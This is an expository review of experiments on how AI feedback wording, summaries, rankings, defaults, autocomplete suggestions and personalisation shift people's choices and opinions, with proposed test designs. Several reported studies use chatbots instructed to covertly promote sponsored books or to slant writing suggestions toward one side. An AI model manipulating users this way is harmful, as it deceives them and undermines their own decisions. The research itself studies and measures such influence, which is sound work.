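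Reactance is resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom. Someone who hears "You should not eat that" may want the meal more, even if she agrees with the advice. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) cites an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which people found a direct request less threatening when it ended with a reminder that they were free to refuse. Those given the reminder also complied more often than those given a plain direct request or a polite one.

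### Objecting to what someone plans to do

Cox and colleagues tested reactance by having a chatbot object to people's plans. Each of 158 participants imagined two situations. In one, a person with high blood pressure had decided to eat better but now wanted fast food. Participants told the chatbot the plan, and it objected in one of three styles:

- The direct chatbot told them what they should not do and what they should do instead.
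- The polite chatbot suggested an alternative, with phrases such as "have you considered".
- The "verbal leakage" chatbot seemed to let its disapproval slip, hesitated, and then made a milder suggestion.

Participants rated the message on seven-point scales and described in their own words how it affected their plan.

| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
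| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers saying they would change the plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Answers reporting no effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |

The polite style produced the least reactance and the strongest intentions to change. Verbal leakage provoked about as much anger as the direct style, but people found it more persuasive. Cox and colleagues argue that it is also more engaging, because people found it more surprising than the polite style and some called the polite chatbot bland. The three styles did not differ detectably in how much they made people stop and think.

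The analysis of intentions treats the 316 answers as independent, although each person gave two, so it overstates the certainty of the result. But even if each person's second answer added no information, the p-value would rise only from 0.0004 to about 0.04.

A bigger problem is that the styles differed in content. The direct chatbot gave bare orders, while the polite one often added a reason, such as that vegetables might be healthier. People may have responded to the reason as well as the politeness. The experiment also had no group whose plan went unchallenged, so it can't show whether the direct style backfired or merely helped less. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", but a few such comments don't show how common that response was.

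These are also intentions about imaginary plans, and actual behaviour can show the opposite effect. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Rea and colleagues in which a robot encouraged people to exercise, either politely or impolitely. People saw the polite robot as friendly, though sometimes insincere, but they exercised harder with the impolite one.

### Making people think again

An earlier experiment came closer to measuring behaviour. In *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!*, Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues (2024) had 30 people order three-course meals from a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. Everyone first ordered without feedback, then placed two more orders. In one, the assistant said, unprompted, that a dish was high in cholesterol. In the other, it offered feedback and, if the person accepted, said that a dish was high in salt. After either comment,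 it asked whether the person wanted to reconsider.

People listened to the menu options again more often after either kind of feedback. After the unrequested remark, they also took roughly 0.2 to 1.2 seconds longer to answer the question about changing their order. Dubiel and colleagues are inconsistent about whether people changed what they ordered. In one analysis they report more changes with feedback than without it, but they later say that the unrequested remark made people curious without changing their selections. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback makes people reconsider a choice than that it makes them choose differently.

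Participants found the assistant more persuasive when it gave feedback, but on an 11-point scale they rated the unrequested remark roughly one point less appropriate than no feedback. In interviews, 20 of the 30 said they had reconsidered their choices, and 11 found the feedback patronising and unwelcome.

Participants always ordered without feedback first, so they may have behaved differently later only because they knew the system better. The feedback also combined a nutritional fact with a prompt to reconsider. A follow-up test could give one group the prompt alone and another the prompt and the fact, and randomise whether participants order with or without feedback first. If both groups changed their orders equally often, the nudge would come from the prompt, and the assistant could produce it by asking "Are you sure?" about any dish.

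### Encouragement during a task

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) tested coaching with a task that people could pass or fail. They asked 470 people to find an embassy on a map of a fictional city. Some got written directions one step at a time, and the others got help from a chatbot that was either friendly and encouraging or brief and task-focused.

About 76% of people using the friendly chatbot found the embassy, compared with 62% of those using the task-focused one. The friendly chatbot's users also rated the conversation about 6 points higher on a scale from 19 to 133. But people given plain written directions, with no encouragement, succeeded most often.

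Both comparisons involve differences besides tone. The written directions included details such as which of several churches was the right one, while both chatbots were instructed to give those details only if asked. Derner and colleagues suggest that conversation adds effort to a simple task, but missing information could also explain why the chatbots' users did worse.

The friendly chatbot was also told to repeat the directions patiently if the user was confused, while the task-focused one was told not to suggest any clarification. The friendly version may have helped more because it explained more. Derner and colleagues propose that its warmth kept people engaged, but users sent about the same number of messages to both versions.

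People's satisfaction with the conversation was a poor guide to whether they found the embassy. Those who found it were not detectably more satisfied than those who didn't. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied but less likely to find it.

### Comments on people's work

Few trials vary the wording of AI feedback on people's work and then measure how they use it. Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025) report the most informative one in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*. They asked 137 people to write a cover letter for a fictional job. Several days later, participants received harsh AI-written criticism and a score, then revised their letters.

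The experiment had a 2×2 design. Half the participants also got a short summary that presented the criticism as an opportunity to improve. Separately, the researchers told participants that they had scored either 4 or 2 out of 5 "among all candidates", with the score chosen at random regardless of the letter's quality.

| | Positive summary instead of none | Low score instead of high |
|---|---|---|
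| How people felt | Saw the feedback as fairer and felt more competent | Felt worse about the feedback |
| How much they rewrote | No detectable effect | More |
| Quality of the new letter | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The summary also made people think they had put in more effort and written a better letter, although the measurements didn't show either. The low score did make people rewrite more. On a scale where 1 means the old and new letters used the same words in the same proportions, the average similarity was 0.81 after a low score and 0.87 after a high one.

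This result doesn't mean that low scores generally motivate people. Everyone had to lengthen the letter from 250 words to at least 280, so the experiment could not show whether discouraged people would have given up. There was also no group without a score, so the low score may have increased effort or the high one may have reduced it. The message combined a mark with a comparison, and either could have caused the difference.

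Other evidence suggests the opposite. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people told at random that they had performed well did better than those told they had performed badly. Meyer and colleagues describe a study in which negative feedback made students feel less confident and more threatened, and they did not use it.

Naveed and Fain's email experiment also found a change in activity without a detectable change in quality. People wrote two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after an AI commented on them. Those whose AI put accuracy first added an average of 14.7 words, compared with 6.7 for those with the mildly sycophantic version. A broader measure of editing showed no significant difference between versions. A language model graded the emails, so it may have missed small improvements that a human reader would notice.

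The evidence on how feedback wording affects job applicants is mostly about their impressions. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026) tested motivational, evaluative and combined feedback in mock AI interviews, with 30 people in each group. Participants found the motivational feedback supportive, the evaluative feedback helpful but distant, and the combination sometimes unclear. These are survey answers, so they don't show whether anyone prepared differently for the next interview.

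Students can prefer one kind of feedback without learning more from it. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), students found AI feedback clearer, more motivating and more satisfying than educators' feedback, but learned about as much from each.

Changing the content of feedback can improve work. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 354 students in which teaching assistants either wrote comments themselves or could adopt and edit AI suggestions. The AI-assisted comments led to revisions that were half a standard deviation better. The comments were also more actionable, so the trial can't isolate the effect of their wording.

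The way a system delivers comments can matter even more. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), students made an estimated 0.60 revisions per piece of work when AI comments were part of the workflow, 0.24 when the comments were static, and 0.003 when students had to ask for help. If a redesign makes feedback friendlier and moves it somewhere more prominent, the move could easily account for most of the change in behaviour.

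### One mark worded three ways

Suppose a student scores 14 out of 20 on a practice test. Her previous score was 11, her target is 16, and she ranks 18th out of 30 in her class. A learning app could truthfully put any of these facts first. The mechanisms above suggest how each choice might affect what she does, but not which effect would be strongest.

| Headline | Decision it could make likelier | How it could backfire |
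|---|---|---|
| "14 out of 20: up 3 marks" | Keep practising the same way | She feels she has done enough and stops |
| "14 out of 20: 2 marks short of your target" | Redo the questions she missed | She decides the target is out of reach |
| "14 out of 20: 18th out of 30" | Practise to overtake classmates | She switches to a subject where she ranks higher |

If each student saw only one of these messages, the test would compare different information as well as different wording. To isolate the framing, the app should show everyone all four facts and change only the headline:

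1. Select students who have improved but are still below their target, so that every headline would be true for them.
2. Randomly assign each student to one of the three headlines or to a plain "14 out of 20", using her own figures.
3. Immediately offer three choices in random order: redo the missed questions, start the next topic or stop.
4. Record how long each student practises over the following week, then give everyone a new test of equal difficulty.
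5. Ask what students thought of the message, but report this separately from what they did.

The analysis must include students who stop. Otherwise, a discouraging message can look effective because only the most determined students remain. The average practice time for everyone who saw a message is:

average practice time = share who continue × average time among those who continue

Suppose 80% of students continue after the progress headline and practise for 20 minutes on average, while 50% continue after the shortfall headline and practise for 28 minutes. Across all students, the progress headline produces more practice, averaging 16 minutes per student compared with 14. Comparing only the students who continue would make the shortfall headline look better.

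The rank headline could make low-ranked students practise more and high-ranked students practise less, so researchers should plan to compare these groups. They should also check whom the app compares students with. A student who ranks 18th in a strong class might be in the top third of all users, and although both ranks would be true, they could lead the student to different decisions.

The test compares three headlines with the plain one, so it needs about 510 students per group, or just over 2,000 in total, to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who redo the missed questions. A single comparison would need 385 per group.

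For a habit such as walking, researchers could randomise the reminders in the same way and record steps for several weeks. They should also count the days when people ignore or switch off the reminders, since a message that gets someone walking at first may later annoy them into muting the app.

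## Testing summaries, rankings and suggested wording

An AI system can steer a choice through what it includes, puts first, preselects or offers to write, even when every sentence is true and the system knows nothing about the user. A summary that leaves out a product's main drawback nudges every reader the same way, whereas a sycophantic chatbot picks arguments to suit each user's view. In experiments, text that researchers slanted on purpose, or chose because it was slanted, had the largest effects, much larger than the effect of moving a product to the top of a list.

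### How summaries change their sources

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often a summary gives a different impression from its source. Six language models summarised Amazon reviews of electronics and transcripts of news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative:

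framing change rate = summaries whose label differs from the source's ÷ all summaries

The average rate was 26.42%. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives this example of a tablet review and its summary by GPT-3.5:

| | Original review | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Price, customisation, apps, speed, playing from the cloud, weight, looks | Customisation, apps |
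| Complaints | Storage, awkward extra storage, connection, battery, speakers, manual | Storage, awkward extra storage, connection, battery |
| Conclusion | Returning the tablet | Returning the tablet |
| Label | Neutral | Negative |

Everything in the summary matches the review, but the summary kept two of the seven kinds of praise and four of the six complaints. It is debatable whether this is a distortion, because the reviewer was disappointed enough to return the tablet, and a shopper might think "negative" was the right label for both texts.

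Labelling errors also inflate the rate. In a check on 500 Amazon reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on sources and summaries were independent, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even if no summary changed anything. Three of the four models in the earlier version had roughly that rate on Amazon reviews (14.5% to 16%). Labelling errors probably affect fewer than 15% of pairs, though, because GPT-4o-mini may mislabel a review and its summary in the same way.

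Labelling errors are a less convincing explanation for the results from the two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Alessa and colleagues report in their replies to peer reviewers that these models changed the framing of 27% to 28% of reviews and 42% to 46% of interviews. Adding them raised the overall average from 21.86% to 26.42%, so the problem was no smaller in the newer models tested.

Alessa and colleagues measured how much weight summaries gave to the beginning of a source by splitting each source into thirds and calculating how similar in meaning the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as favouring the beginning if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05, on a scale where 1 means identical. On average, 10.12% of summaries favoured the beginning, with rates of 4% to 8% for the older models and 13% to 24% for Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

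The 0.05 threshold is a rule of thumb, and favouring the beginning of a text is not always a fault, since people often put their main point first and a good summary should reflect that. One peer reviewer objected that the paper had no comparison with summaries written by people, who change emphasis too. Alessa and colleagues replied that people could not write summaries on the scale that companies need. That is a reason to measure the models' slant, but it does not show whether the slant is unusual.

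### From a changed summary to a purchase

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether the changes affect shoppers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading an original review. In their replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues add that people were willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

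The paper and the university both describe this result as people being "32% more likely" to buy. The difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%. But neither figure describes the effect of AI summaries in general, because the test used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. To estimate the effect across all summaries, the result has to be combined with how often such a change happens:

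average effect = share of summaries with the change × effect of the change

For the four models in the earlier version, about 4% of Amazon summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. The average effect on purchases would therefore be about 0.04 × 32, or 1.3 percentage points. The same models more often turned positive reviews neutral, which would presumably reduce purchases. A shop that added such summaries to every product might see no overall increase in sales.

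The effect on a single product could still be large. A shop can generate one summary and show it to every visitor, so a seller whose summary happens to omit the main complaint could gain many customers. However, the participants only said what they would buy.

### Where the summary appears

Amazon and Google often put an AI summary above the reviews or search results it draws on. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this position matters. The study asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog lead, a changing table and bin bags. For each product, participants read a description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews. Half always saw the summary before the reviews, and the other half always saw it after them. Everyone rated the product after every step.

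The researchers rewrote summaries from Amazon to produce a positive and a negative version of each, for example by changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up". This changed the facts as well as the framing, so the difference in effect between the two versions isn't due to framing alone. The comparison of positions avoids this problem because the same text appeared either before or after the reviews.

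The table shows how many points a summary moved people's attitudes in its direction on a five-point scale. The figures are calculated from the paper's statistical model for someone whose initial rating was average.

| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Positive summary | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Averaged over both versions, the summary had more than twice as much effect when it came first (0.89 points compared with 0.39). The results were similar for how likely people said they were to buy. Customer reviews had about the same effect in either position.

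Wang and colleagues conclude that negative summaries are more influential than positive ones. They may be right, but the rating scale could also have contributed to the difference. Someone who rates a product 4 out of 5 after reading the seller's description can then raise that rating by only one point but lower it by three.

They also conclude that the first source anchors people's final judgement. However, their test measured how much ratings changed right after each source appeared, not people's final ratings. When the reviews contradicted the summary, ratings moved further towards the reviews, which would undo some of the summary's earlier effect. A summary's position therefore probably most affects people who stop reading after it. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that this is common, since people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click on the links.

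Participants didn't seem to realise how much the summaries affected them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. This is only indirect evidence that they misjudged the influence, because they ranked helpfulness, not influence. But it suggests that asking users which source they found useful is a poor way to find out which one changed their minds.

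### Rankings

People may choose the first item in a list because they take its position as a recommendation, or because they stop looking once they find something good enough. Researchers can't separate these effects from quality using sales or click figures, since a well-designed system puts better options nearer the top. The problem gets worse if a ranking learns from users' clicks.

Putting options in random order solves this. If position had no effect, the top places would win no more often than their share of the list:

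position effect = share of people who choose a top item − share of items in top places

Suppose a chatbot lists three physiotherapy clinics in a random order for each patient, and 42% of patients choose whichever clinic comes first. If order had no effect, about 33% would do so, so the position effect is about nine percentage points.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Participants picked a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". The search page put sponsored books in the top two of every ten places, and the chatbot put a sponsored book first in each set of five.

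In three other groups, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these groups also got a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

| How the system treated sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| No effect of any kind (chance) | 20% |
| Search page, top places | 22.4% |
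| Chatbot, first place | 26.8% |
| Chatbot, active promotion | 61.2% |
| Chatbot, active promotion with warning and labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot, hidden promotion | 40.7% |

The position effect was 2.4 points on the search page, which could easily be due to chance, and a statistically significant 6.8 points in the chat. The difference between these effects was not significant. Active promotion added another 34 points in the chat, so what the chatbot wrote about the books had a far larger effect than where it placed them.

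The 61.2% is evidence of what a company could do on purpose, so it doesn't measure the size of an unintended nudge. The chatbots praised sponsored books, wrote about 67 more words on each of them, and described the other books flatly or with caveats. Those flat descriptions and caveats were the two strongest predictors of people choosing a sponsored book, although these are correlations because the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation. A system could undersell an option in the same way by accident, for example because its training data contained less about that option, and a tester who checks only for excessive praise would miss it.

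Only 22% of people who used the actively promoting chatbot reported any bias, so a lack of user complaints is weak evidence that a system is neutral.

The choice mattered little to most participants. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of the book, only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. People might resist both position and promotion more when choosing something expensive. But readers often have firm tastes in books, and position could matter more when the options look alike, such as three unfamiliar clinics.

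### Preselected options

People may keep a default, or preselected option, because changing it takes effort, because they read it as advice, or because they never notice they had a choice. Jesse and Jannach group defaults with the order of options and the effort each one requires, since all three change the structure of a decision without changing the options. They also note that some recommendation systems filter out options entirely, which goes beyond a nudge if the user has no other way to find them.

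A chatbot can set a default through its wording. If it says "I'll book the 9:40 train unless you'd prefer another", the 9:40 becomes the default. It could avoid setting one by asking "Would you like the 9:40 or the 10:15?" A chatbot that fills in forms or makes purchases sets many more defaults, such as delivery speed or subscription length, perhaps without anyone having decided what they should be.

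The effect of a default is simple to measure:

default effect = share who end up with A when A is preselected − share who choose A when nothing is

If 70% of travellers take the 9:40 train when the chatbot is about to book it and 50% choose it when asked which train they want, the default effect is 20 percentage points. A test should also preselect the 10:15. If that raises the share who take the 10:15 by a similar amount, the effect comes from the default and not from anything particular to the 9:40. None of the experiments on summaries, books or writing tested a chatbot's defaults this way. The rise in retirement plan participation under automatic enrolment is a poor guide to how much a chatbot's defaults affect choices, because joining a pension involves paperwork and a chatbot's user can reply "10:15, please".

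### Suggested wording and what people write

Writing assistants in email and word processors offer to complete the user's sentences. These suggestions resemble defaults, because accepting one takes less effort than composing a sentence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) call the resulting influence "latent persuasion" in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. Ordinary persuasion is deliberate, but a language model may favour an opinion by accident, and its developers may not know.

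In the best-known early experiment on suggested wording, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested text whenever they paused, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

Judging by the sentences they wrote, people whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. Some of the effect comes from the assistant's own text, since people accepted all or part of a suggestion in about 37% of their sentences. Hurried writers were more affected, but the effect remained clear among people who spent four to six minutes on the task, so haste does not explain all of it.

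To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant, replaying each person's session on screen. The writers said that when a suggestion appeared, they stopped working out their own next point and started judging whether they agreed with the assistant's. Many accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". The writers still felt in control because they could always delete the text.

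Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. People wrote more about a topic if the assistant had suggested it, even in the words they typed themselves. But the suggestions may not have given them the topic, because the assistant continued whatever they had already written. Someone who began with cyberbullying would have received more suggestions about cyberbullying.

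Suggestions may also influence people when nobody has told the assistant to take a side. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports a study in which 47 people wrote both with and without an AI suggestion. Seeing a suggestion brought their wording and sentiment closer to the AI's text, mainly in the task where the AI gave a complete answer. The effect was smaller in the creative task, where the AI offered only a starting structure. Of the paper's four measures of similarity, only the one for sentiment would remain significant after the Holm correction.

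### What people believe after writing

Jakesch and colleagues also asked people for their own opinion after the task. In the group whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant had an effect of 0.19 in the other direction. Most people in both assisted groups called the suggestions balanced. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed the slant.

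The unaided group is an imperfect baseline because it had no assistant at all, rather than an unslanted one. But the two groups with slanted assistants can be compared directly, and their opinions differed in the expected direction. Both groups had help with writing, so help alone can't explain that difference.

Members of the same team tested the effect on more topics in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). Dolan (2026) describes the two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up almost half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided.

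A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less. The arguments were the same, so how people encountered them made a difference. A sentence that appears where people are typing is harder to ignore than a list they can skim.

Opinions also shifted among the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions. These people chose to reject the suggestions, so they may differ from the unaided group in other ways. But this difference probably makes the shift look smaller than it was. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so those who accepted nothing were likely less favourable to its view from the start.

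The second experiment dealt with this problem better by measuring 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who used the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of the unaided group didn't change. Telling people about the slant, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

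Researchers don't yet know why writing with the assistant changes people's opinions. People may infer what they believe from what they have just written, adjust their opinions to avoid contradicting the text, or find the assistant's arguments easier to remember.

All these assistants were instructed to take one side, so a product with a slight accidental slant would presumably have a smaller effect. The experiments also measured opinions only shortly after the task. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, points out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election, but no experiment here recorded a vote or any other decision. There is good evidence that slanted suggestions change what people write and, at least briefly, what they believe, but it is unknown whether they change what people do.

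### How to test presentation while keeping the facts

The same basic test works for summaries, rankings, defaults and suggested wording:

1. Run the real system many times on the same request. Count how often each fact or option appears, comes first or is preselected.
2. List the facts that matter to the decision, and make sure that everyone in the test can see all of them.
3. Change one feature, using the comparisons in the table.
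4. Have people make a choice with real consequences, such as which product they will receive. Ask what they believe and what they think of the system separately.
5. Multiply the effect by how often the real system produces that feature, as with the summaries that turned reviews positive.

| Feature | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Order | The same options and descriptions, in a random order for each person |
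| Summary | Two summaries with the same facts but different emphasis, each shown above the full source |
| Default | Nothing preselected, A preselected, B preselected |
| Suggested wording | No suggestions, suggestions leaning each way, and the same arguments as a list |

To test suggested wording, participants should write about a decision before making it. For example, a manager could write notes on two equally qualified candidates with the assistant's help, then decide which one to promote. The test should randomise which candidate the suggestions favour, and the group working without the assistant should see the same facts about the candidates as the assisted group.

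If a summary omits facts, a tester also needs to know how much of its effect comes from the omission and how much from the wording and order of what remains. A third group that reads the summary followed by the missing facts can help separate these. Suppose 50% of people buy a product after reading the full reviews, 70% after the summary, and 55% after the summary with the missing complaints added. Restoring the complaints removes 15 points of the 20-point increase. The other five could come from the summary's emphasis or from the complaints appearing last. A fourth group that reads the complaints first would help show which.

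## Testing personalised advice and recommendations

A personalised system changes its answer depending on who is asking, so it can nudge one user and not another. Someone who tests it only from a blank account will miss these differences. The evidence on how personalisation affects people is mixed. In one experiment, arguments tied to people's own circumstances made them much more likely to change a decision, while in another, such arguments made an AI slightly less persuasive. Tests of the models are more consistent, and show that stored memories often make a model agree with its user more.

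### Three things a system can adapt

Suppose a chatbot knows from earlier conversations that the nurse with the job offer writes in a breezy style, has a mortgage and lives in the east of the city. It could use this information in three ways:

- **Style-based personalisation** adapts the manner of speaking. The chatbot gives her the usual advice in short, cheerful sentences.
- **Context-based personalisation** adapts the framing and emphasis of the arguments. The chatbot tells her that a permanent contract would make the mortgage safer.
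- **Item selection** shows different people different options. A job site lists hospitals in the east of the city and leaves out a research post in the west.

A real product can combine all three. In June 2026, ChatGPT gained a personal finance feature that lets users connect their accounts and save "financial memories". Rahman and colleagues describe OpenAI's launch example, which shows a generic and a personalised answer to the same question about saving money. Both answers recommend spending less and automating savings, but the personalised one bases its reasoning on the user's salary and location.

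It can be appropriate for personalisation to affect a decision. A nurse with a mortgage has good reason to value a permanent contract, and an adviser who ignored the mortgage would give worse advice. The tester needs to find out which personal details change the answer and whether they are relevant to the decision.

### How a profile gets into an answer

Chatbots don't usually retrain their model on each user. Instead, software around the model stores notes about the user and adds them to later prompts. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, divide this process into three steps:

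1. **Extraction.** After a conversation, a language model writes short notes, such as "has a mortgage" and "is leaning towards the new job".
2. **Retrieval.** When the nurse asks another question, the software looks up notes that seem relevant to it.
3. **Formatting.** The software puts these notes in the prompt, often with an instruction on how to use them.

The notes then affect the answer just as the nurse's own question does, although she may not know they are there.

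*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had asked for 4.64% of them. The system had extracted the rest from conversations automatically.

The instruction in the last step can cause a harmless note to nudge the user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes two sample prompts for research on memory. The "ordinary" prompt supplies the 20 memories most similar to the question and allows the model to personalise the framing of a factual answer. The "aggressive" prompt tells the model to tailor "examples, emphasis, and framing" even when the question is general. A developer might write such an instruction only to make answers feel personal, but it directly instructs the model to personalise answers based on context.

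### The same stocks with a personal argument

In their stock-ranking experiment, Rahman and colleagues tested style-based and context-based personalisation separately. They showed 240 US investors data on three drug companies, along with arguments for and against each. The companies were real but unnamed, and no ranking was clearly correct. Participants ranked the companies as long-term investments before and after talking to an AI that argued for a particular ranking.

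The researchers assigned the AI's ranking in advance and used all six possible orders equally often. The AI always presented the ranking as its own judgement, followed the same six stages of argument and drew on the same evidence.

The AI matched its manner to the personality scores of half the participants, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. For half the participants, chosen independently of the first group, it tied every reply to a fact about their life, such as their job, income or household, and appealed to their values.

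| | No personal context | Personal context | No matched style | Matched style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (0–4 scale of distance) | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Felt influenced (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |

Personal context clearly made people reconsider more often and moved their rankings closer to the AI's. Matched style had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. It may still have made some people reconsider, since the estimated difference was 12.5 percentage points, but on average it didn't move their rankings closer to the AI's.

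Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed any of seven ratings of the AI, including its trustworthiness, its intelligence and the correctness of its ranking. An additional analysis suggested that any effect of personal context on six of these ratings was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The seventh, likeability, may have fallen slightly.

Participants noticed the tailoring. They rated the AI's use of their circumstances at 5.57 out of 7 with personal context and 3.39 without it, and they felt more influenced with it. The tailoring evidently still worked, though it might have worked even better on people who hadn't noticed it.

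Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. The gap between their ratings of the AI's top and bottom choices moved in the AI's favour by 27.6 points with personal context and 27.4 points without it, which makes the effect of personal context look smaller. Personal context changed the order of people's choices without detectably changing this measure of how strongly they preferred one to another. It may mainly affect close decisions.

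Nobody invested any money, and no group ranked the stocks twice without talking to an AI. About 27% of people changed their ranking when the AI used neither kind of personalisation, and some of them might have done so just by thinking again. The experiment also can't show which personal details mattered, because the AI used many of them together.

### An assistant that persuaded less when it personalised

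Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, who also tested warm answers to factual questions, got a different result in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). They asked 407 people in the UK to judge a plan for flood barriers in a fictional city. Participants read an expert assessment that recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, then said whether they approved this budget and how confident they were in the experts. An AI then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered again.

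All versions of the AI used the same counterarguments. The personalised version introduced them with a phrase such as "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by the person's job, studies or hobby. It then explained them with terms and analogies from that field. The researchers also varied whether the AI was warm or neutral.

The neutral version without personal context lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding personal context reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The warm version with personal context was about as persuasive as the neutral version without it, and the 3.6-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

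These effects are uncertain. The p-values for warmth, personal context and their combination were 0.031, 0.033 and 0.017, and none would be significant after a Holm correction for three tests. The result is better evidence that personalisation doesn't always help an AI persuade people than that it generally backfires.

The versions also didn't differ detectably in their effect on decisions. Among people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the AI, depending on the version. "Most persuasive" therefore refers only to the plain assistant's effect on confidence.

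### Why the results might differ

| | Rahman and colleagues | Yazan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A personal investment ranking | A public budget in a fictional city |
| Personal details | Job, income, household, age, location, values and others | Job or studies, and hobbies |
| Use of the details | Reasons why a point mattered to the person | Analogies and familiar terms |
| AI knew the person's first answer | Yes | No |
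| Participants knew about the tailoring in advance | No | Yes |
| Effect of personal context on beliefs | No detectable effect on confidence or investment likelihood | About 7 points less persuasion in a neutral tone |
| Effect of personal context on decisions | More people changed their ranking | None detected |

The most plausible explanation is relevance. Income and age affect how much investment risk a person can take, so a reply that mentions them may give that person a reason to weigh the evidence differently. A gardener learns nothing about a flood budget from a comparison with watering plants. Yazan and colleagues suggest that such additions diluted the AI's arguments. The personalised answers were about 21 words longer, and personal context alone no longer had a significant effect once the analysis controlled for length and readability.

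People may also have resisted because the AI announced that it was tailoring its answer. The researchers had told them to expect this, and an open reference to their background could have looked like an attempt to win them over. Rahman and colleagues' participants also noticed the tailoring, but it appeared within the argument.

Another possibility is that a change in confidence was too small to affect a yes-or-no decision. A ranking of three stocks can change partly, when two of them swap places, but the budget question allowed no partial change.

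The experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right. A direct test could use the investment task and tie the same argument to either a relevant fact about the person, such as their income, or an irrelevant one, such as their hobby. The replies should be equally long, and half of them should include a statement that the advice is personalised.

### What personalisation does once a system leans

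Rahman and colleagues built an assistant to defend a given ranking, and Yazan and colleagues built one to argue against the experts. The experiments show what personalisation can do once a system promotes a particular answer, but they provide no evidence that ordinary systems do so.

The effect across all users depends on how often the system leans each way:

net shift towards A = (share of users advised to choose A − share advised to choose B) × effect of personalisation on following the advice

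Suppose a chatbot advises 55% of nurses to accept a job and 45% to decline. If personal context makes an extra 10 in every 100 nurses follow its advice, the share who accept rises by (0.55 − 0.45) × 10, or one percentage point. If the advice were split evenly, the share wouldn't change, although some nurses would still make a different decision.

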